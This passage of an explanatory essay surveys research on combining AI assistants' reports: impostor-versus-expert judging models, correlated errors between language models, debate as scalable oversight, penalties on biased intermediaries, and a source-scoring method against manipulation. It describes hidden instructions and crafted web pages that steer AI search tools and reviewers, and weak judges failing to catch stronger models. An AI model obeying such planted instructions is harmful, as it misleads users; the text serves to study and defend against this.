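3. Suppose she tossed a coin in that case. The impostor would then favour moderate reports, because numbers near the middle are more often consistent with her estimate.
4. To remove that advantage, she more often picks the more extreme of two consistent reports.

With a maximum error of 0.5, an impostor that reports 0 passes the judge's check half the time and wins 42 percent of the time when it passes. One that reports 1 passes only a quarter of the time but wins 83 percent of the time when it does. Both win about 21 percent of the time overall, so an impostor has no reason to prefer moderate reports and can spread its reports over the whole range, as the true answers are spread.

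The expert faces the same selection rule but has one advantage, which is that the truth always passes the check. A false report might not, and the rule gives no bonus large enough to make up for that risk. The expert therefore tells the truth. How well the judge does depends on how much she already knows:

| Maximum error in the judge's own estimate | She picks the expert | She learns the exact answer for certain |
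|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 58% |
| 0.25 | 89% | 77% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 90% |

The impostor does favour moderate reports in several extensions of the model, including one where extreme truths are rare enough and one where the judge trusts one speaker more from the start. If she thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the first speaker is the expert, and her maximum error is 0.5, an impostor speaking first reports only numbers between −0.43 and 0.43. Hörner and Onuchic predict that a well-regarded chatbot without the facts will invent safer answers than an obscure one.

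The result is encouraging for training on comparisons, but real raters may not follow the rule it requires. Hörner and Onuchic cite Sharma and colleagues (2024), who found that human preference data rewards answers that match users' beliefs. Raters who break ties in favor of such answers encourage the moderate, agreeable fabrications that the judge in the model discourages.

The result also assumes that the speakers have no stake in what the judge believes about the facts, so it doesn't cover an assistant that earns a commission. And it requires one speaker to know everything relevant that the other knows. The proof fails if each has its own independent, imperfect evidence, as two assistants searching different parts of the web would.

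### Assistants that make the same mistakes

All these models assume that the second source differs from the first in a useful way, but two AI assistants may not. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

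*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. It also found that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves.

Suppose two assistants are each wrong on 10 percent of questions, and they give the same wrong answer in 60 percent of the cases where both are wrong.

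| When one is wrong, the other is also wrong | Questions on which both are wrong | Chance that an answer they agree on is false |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time (independent errors) | 1% | 0.7% |
| 50% of the time | 5% | 3.4% |
| 80% of the time | 8% | 5.2% |

Agreement still helps in the last row, but it only halves a single assistant's error rate instead of cutting it by more than 90%. A user who treats agreement as proof will be overconfident.

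Two assistants that rely on the same web page will repeat its errors, just as a model and its checker can. Shared commercial interests can also keep errors from being corrected. If A's maker pays commissions to the companies behind both assistants, neither company has a reason to contradict the other's praise of A. Before counting two assistants as two sources, an auditor should check who pays the companies, how often the assistants cite the same pages, and how often they give the same wrong answer to questions with known answers.

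### Models that argue before a judge

A user can make two models oppose each other by telling one to argue for A and the other to argue for B, but these instructions alone don't penalize lying. Vaccari notes that senders with opposed interests can't convey any information when lying carries no penalty, but reveal everything when they can't lie at all. A debate should therefore help most when the judge can check some of what the debaters say.

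In the best-known debate experiment, reported in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two models argued for different answers to questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. They could quote the story, and the judge could see which quotations were genuine. Model judges reached 76 percent accuracy and human judges 88 percent, compared with 48 and 60 percent without debate.

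Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, tested more kinds of question. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser who had to argue for a randomly chosen answer. They also did better with debate than alone when the debaters had a text that the judges lacked, but results were mixed when the debaters had no such advantage.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025) covers a situation closer to that of a voter or patient. People judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change after hearing from either one AI adviser or two with opposing positions. Accuracy was 4 to 10 percent higher with two. On the COVID-19 claims, the gain was smaller for sceptics, whose starting beliefs were further from the evidence, than for people with mainstream views (4.7 percent compared with 15.2 percent).

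A large gap in ability between debaters and judge may also limit the benefit. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), weaker models oversaw stronger ones in four games, including debate. With a gap of 400 points on a general rating scale, oversight succeeded in 51.7 percent of debates, compared with less than 14 percent in each of the other games. Even the rate for debate would leave many false claims undetected. All these models are older than the ones people use now, which are better at both debating and judging.

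Theoretical results conflict on whether the second source should hear the first. Vaccari, in *Efficient communication in organizations*, finds that the only efficient, simple and collusion-proof arrangement has opposed senders report one after the other. In Hörner and Onuchic's model, a well-informed judge does worse when the second speaker can hear the first, presumably because an impostor can then stay close to the expert's answer. These results suggest letting the second assistant see the first one's answer when both know the facts but have opposite interests, and keeping their answers separate when one of them may know nothing.

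## Anticipating how candidates and sellers respond

The models so far treat the two candidates or products as fixed. In practice, a candidate can change their platform to win an assistant's recommendation, and a manufacturer can redesign a machine or rewrite its web pages. A penalty that changes what an assistant reports can therefore also change the candidates and products it reports on.

### Two candidates court a news outlet

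Vaccari's model of a voter and a biased news outlet appeared earlier with two fixed options. In the full model, the candidates first choose their policies. The voter and the outlet both want a competent winner but disagree about policy.

1. The incumbent announces a policy. The challenger sees it and announces another.
2. The outlet learns how much better one candidate is in quality and reports on it, with the same gain and lying cost as before.
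3. The voter reads the report and votes.

The candidates care only about winning, and they choose their policies before anyone knows which of them is better.

Suppose policies lie on a scale where the outlet's favourite is 0 and the voter's is 1. The voter loses the squared distance between 1 and the winner's policy, and gains the incumbent's quality advantage if the incumbent wins. That advantage is equally likely to be anything from −3 to 3. The outlet's gain is 1. The figures below follow from Vaccari's formulas.

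At k = 1, the incumbent can't safely offer 1, which is what the voter wants. If both candidates offered 1, each would win half the time. If the challenger offered 0.75 instead, the outlet would prefer the challenger unless the incumbent's quality was at least 0.44 higher. The outlet could persuade the voter whenever it preferred the challenger, so the challenger would win 57 percent of the time. The incumbent can't safely offer the outlet's favourite either, because a challenger who then offered 1 would win 58 percent of the time. The incumbent does best to offer 0.25, and the challenger replies with 0.

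When lying is cheaper, pleasing the voter stops paying. At k = 0.1, a challenger who offered 1 against an incumbent at 0 would win only 40 percent of the time. Both candidates therefore adopt the outlet's favourite policy. This happens whenever

k ≤ gain/(4w²D⁴),

where D is the distance between the two favourite policies and w is the weight of policy relative to quality. In the example, the threshold is 0.25.

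Once the policies are identical, the outlet and the voter have nothing left to disagree about, since both want the better candidate. The outlet reports the truth every time and the voter always picks the better candidate, but the voter is worse off than at any higher k:

| k | Incumbent's policy | Challenger's policy | False reports | Wrong choices | Voter's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
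| Up to 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0 | 10% | 5% | −0.12 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 17% | 8% | −0.04 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 8% | 4% | 0.33 |
| 16 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 4% | 2% | 0.53 |
| Extremely high | 1 | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |

Raising the penalty k from 0.25 to 1 increases the share of false reports from zero to one in six. The voter still gains, because the incumbent's better policy outweighs the extra mistakes. Vaccari proves that the voter's payoff never falls as k rises. But the payoff stays flat until k reaches the threshold, so money spent enforcing a weaker penalty is wasted.

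With no outlet, both candidates would offer 1 and the voter would choose blindly, for an average payoff of 0. In the example, the outlet therefore helps the voter only when k is above about 1.1. Vaccari suggests that a ban on political news just before an election could help voters in such cases. An assistant that declines to compare candidates might have a similar effect. But if the quality advantage ranged from −5 to 5, choosing the better candidate would matter more, and the voter would be better off with the outlet at every k.

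### Why counting falsehoods fails here

A regulator who counted false reports would find none in the first row of the table and conclude that raising k to 1 had backfired. Vaccari calls it "challenging, if not impossible" to infer from an outlet's reporting whether such a law works.

Counting wrong choices also fails, although it was the better measure when the options were fixed. It compares the voter's choice only with the other candidate, so it doesn't show that both platforms have become worse. A regulator would also need to compare the candidates' platforms before and after the penalty took effect.

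Something similar could happen with products. Suppose the company behind a shopping assistant profits from dishwashers that work only with its app, and shoppers would rather do without the app. If the company can easily steer shoppers, two competing manufacturers may both build the app in. The assistant can then compare their machines honestly, and an audit will find no lies or biased recommendations. This is only an analogy, since Vaccari doesn't model sellers, who also compete on price.

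### Who sets the penalty

Vaccari also asks what penalty a politician would choose. In the example, the incumbent wins half the time when k is 0.25 or less. Above that, the challenger can use the second move to win the outlet's support, and the incumbent's chance falls to a low of 48.5 percent when k is about 2.9. As k increases further, the chance rises towards 50 percent without reaching it.

An incumbent who cares only about winning therefore sets k at 0.25 or below, which is the worst choice for the voter. A challenger who controlled the law would set k at 2.9, giving the voter a payoff of 0.26. The voter would want k as high as possible.

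The incumbent has only a weak motive to set a low penalty, k, because a very high k would give almost the same chance of winning. Vaccari therefore considers voters who also judge the incumbent by the law itself. If these voters react strongly enough, the incumbent sets a penalty slightly harsher than the one they want. In one illustration, voters want a k of 10 and the incumbent chooses about 10.5. If they react less sharply, the incumbent returns to a k of about 0.25.

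This favours giving the decision to an unelected body. A government could also use a harsh law to punish accurate but unwelcome reports, a danger Vaccari's model leaves out.

### Assumptions and variants

The result holds only if candidates keep their promises and the voter knows the outlet's bias and reasons correctly. It also concerns the equilibrium that is worst for the voter. Across all the equilibria Vaccari considers, raising k improves the voter's worst outcome but not the best one.

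Vaccari tests several changes to the model:

- If the candidates announce their policies at the same time, both still adopt the outlet's favourite at or below the same threshold. At intermediate values of k, they choose their policies partly at random. Neither has the second move, so the incumbent's reason for wanting a low penalty presumably disappears.
- If the outlet's gain depends on the policies, the candidates adopt the same policy only in the limit, as k approaches zero or becomes extremely large. No positive, finite penalty then makes reports completely truthful. Vaccari doesn't work out the voter's welfare for this case.
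- If a challenger who is indifferent between two policies picks the one the voter prefers, false reports and the voter's payoff both jump at the threshold instead of rising gradually.

A 2022 version of the paper adds competing outlets and an outlet that can withhold information, and Vaccari reports that most of the qualitative findings still hold. None of the versions includes the cost of enforcement, which could outweigh the voter's gain.

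For AI systems, the most doubtful assumption is that candidates know what the intermediary wants. Some preferences are public. Chinese rules from 2023, for example, require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Most developers elsewhere don't announce a preferred policy. Candidates and sellers can adapt without knowing the preferred policy if they know what kinds of pages assistants tend to use.

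### Content written for AI answers

In experiments, Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2024) found in *GEO* that adding quotations, statistics and citations to a web page made AI-generated answers draw on it more. An invented statistic might work as well as a real one.

Hidden instructions are a cruder method. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) cites a report of scientific preprints containing hidden text meant to steer AI reviewers. It also cites Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), who showed that carefully written web pages could make commercial AI search tools favour those pages. They describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every seller gains by manipulating the model but the answers become worse for everyone.

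Jiang and colleagues point out that such manipulation does more damage in a summary than in a list of search results. Readers can skip a misleading page in a list, but the same page can change the whole answer in a summary.

Propaganda sites may be doing this too, but the evidence is weaker. In 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that leading chatbots often repeated false claims spread by the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites. A later study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* found few such cases and suggested that they arose mainly where reliable outlets had published little. It is well established that chatbots sometimes cite these sites, but the idea that the operators write for models rather than people is an inference from how much the sites publish and how few people read them.

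Penalties on assistants could make planted content more valuable. If a company pays a penalty for every claim that its assistant can't support with a source, the company has a reason to make the assistant favor pages that are easy to quote. A manufacturer can publish as many of these pages as it likes.

### One party's newspaper in Japan

The most detailed evidence about elections comes from a study of Japan's 2026 snap election, which one of its two researchers describes in Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*. In the last week of the campaign, the researchers gave 36,300 invented voter profiles to GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and the older GPT-4o Mini, and asked which party each voter should choose.

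The recommendations depended mainly on voters' policy positions. Changing a voter's position on one issue shifted the share of recommendations for a party by 50 to 98 percentage points, while changing gender or region shifted it by 0.5 to 7 points. But the models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party, which holds about 0.9 percent of lower-house seats, to left-leaning voters, even though at least three other parties had broadly similar positions on the issues tested. The researchers later repeated the basic experiment with the newest models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and all four would probably give a left-leaning voter the same answer.

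The party publishes a daily newspaper, *Shimbun Akahata*, which is free to read online. Major Japanese newspapers have restricted AI companies' web crawlers, and two of them, Asahi Shimbun and Nikkei, are suing Perplexity. The party's website was among the sources the models cited most. Asked to classify 30 web addresses as news media or public relations, the models got every major newspaper and broadcaster right but often classified the party's site as independent journalism.

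In the study, the models converged on one party, often cited its site and often mistook that site for journalism. Free Systems offers the newspaper's availability only as a possible explanation for the citations. The party may also state its positions more clearly than its rivals do, or appear more often in the models' training data. Researchers could test the explanation by removing the party's pages from the search results, or adding equally detailed pages for the other parties, and checking whether the recommendations spread across more parties.

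The finding also isn't evidence that the party adapted to AI, because it founded *Akahata* in 1928, long before chatbots existed. Free Systems predicts that parties will start writing for models and suggests that some already do so informally, but gives no examples. If the explanation is right, though, other parties have a strong reason to copy the Communists' approach.

Free Systems suggests that election authorities or nonpartisan groups publish every party's positions in a common format that AI systems can read. Voting-advice websites already collect such data, and Germany's Wahl-O-Mat had more than 21 million users in 2021. Publishing positions this way would give the parties equal access to the models, but it wouldn't show whether a party's record matches its promises. An assistant that repeats promises without checking them rewards whoever writes the most attractive ones.

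### Scoring sources by informative agreement

Jiang and colleagues propose making manipulation unprofitable by dropping unreliable sources before an assistant writes its answer. Their method doesn't require anyone to know the truth.

1. The system retrieves several sources and splits them at random into two groups.
2. It drafts a summary of each group and breaks the draft into single claims.
3. A language model judges whether each source supports, contradicts or doesn't address the claims drawn from the other group. A source therefore can't influence the claims used to judge it.
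4. The system scores every source, drops those below a cutoff and writes the answer from the rest.

Two sources agree if both support a claim or both contradict it. For each pair of sources, the score is

agreement on the same claim − agreement on two different claims,

averaged over all claims. A source's final score is its average over all the other sources. Subtracting the second term removes agreement that has nothing to do with the content of the claims. The table assumes that half of the claims are true and that the other sources are accurate and address every claim.

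| What the source does | Agreement on the same claim | Agreement on different claims | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports accurately | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Reverses the truth on a tenth of claims | 90% | 50% | 0.40 |
| Supports everything | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Contradicts everything | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Reverses the truth on every claim | 0% | 50% | −0.50 |

In general, the expected score against one other source is

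2π(1 − π) × a₁a₂ × η₁η₂.

Here π is the share of claims that are true, and a₁ and a₂ are how often each source addresses a claim. Each source's η measures how informative it is: the chance that it supports a true claim minus the chance that it supports a false one. Lying lowers a source's own η, so honesty gives the highest expected score if the other sources are informative.

The formula also shows that honest sources get low scores when nearly every claim is true, because agreement then carries little information. For example, if accurate sources each address half of the claims, their average score falls below 0.06, the cutoff used in the main tests, once more than about 86 percent of the claims are true.

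### Conditions for honesty to pay

Jiang and colleagues prove that honest reporting is a source's best strategy under several conditions. The other sources must be informative on average. Their errors must be independent, so they can't copy one another. Whether a source addresses a claim can't depend on whether the claim is true, so the proof doesn't cover a manufacturer that leaves out a machine's faults.

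Sources also have to value being included in the answer, regardless of what it leads readers to believe. This condition fits a news site that wants visitors better than a manufacturer that wants sales. If an honest page appears in 90 percent of answers and a page with a false durability claim appears in 85 percent, the manufacturer gains from the false claim once it makes each appearance worth 6 percent more.

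The method also needs many claims. Suppose sources have accurate information, half of the claims are true, and the designer wants a guarantee against sources that reverse the truth on at least a fifth of claims. If honesty may fall short of the best strategy by at most 5 percent of the value of being included, the published formula requires about 1,700 claims. A smaller number may be enough in practice, but an ordinary answer contains far fewer than 1,700.

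A source can lie often and still pass the cutoff. In the idealised example, it could reverse the truth on 44 percent of claims and still score 0.06. Scores are lower when sources skip many claims, so there is less room to lie in practice, but a seller may need only one lie. The paper also analyses a rule under which a source's chance of inclusion rises steadily with its score. Every false claim then reduces the source's exposure, and the proof no longer requires a large number of claims.

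### Test results

The researchers tested the method on 1,100 questions from Natural Questions, a set of Google queries, and 1,299 from ClashEval, which covers topics such as news and drugs. For each question they generated seven sources. Four were reliable, one was correct but very short, one was plausible but false, and one was false and contained instructions meant to hijack the model.

| Method | Correct answers, Natural Questions | Correct answers, ClashEval |
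|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | 25.1% | 15.6% |
| Model told to include only majority claims | 27.5% | 30.2% |
| Only claims that most sources support | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| Unreliable sources dropped | 72.3% | 77.1% |

The improvement is large, but the test favoured the method. The reliable sources were paraphrases of the same reference text, so they agreed with each other more than independent web pages would. The summaries came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small 2025 model. Newer models are probably harder to hijack, so the method would improve their summaries less.

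The method cost about 7 cents per question, which is a lot for a free service. Jiang and colleagues suggest running it on a sample of questions and using the results to build a reputation for each source. A company that earns commissions from a source would still have a reason to keep that source.

### Sources that collude

In one test, the researchers added four sources that contradicted every claim. A simple majority score rewarded these sources and ranked the hijacking source above the truthful ones. The new method scored all four near zero because their answers matched as often across different claims as on the same claim.

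Sources that coordinate on specific lies are much harder to catch. Suppose half of the claims are true, and four of seven sources tell the same lies about a fifth of the claims, calling some true claims false and some false claims true. If the other three sources are accurate, the copies score 0.40 on average and the accurate sources 0.37. With three copies and four accurate sources, the accurate sources score higher, but all seven still pass the cutoff. A manufacturer could easily produce the copies by putting the same text on several websites, so a system that uses this method should first check who owns the sites and count copies as one source.

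Honest sources can create the same problem when they share a mistake. If six pages call a cleaning product harmless because they all relied on the same outdated test, a seventh that correctly reports dangerous fumes will score badly on that claim. A designer could exempt safety warnings from the scoring and have a person check them against the original evidence.
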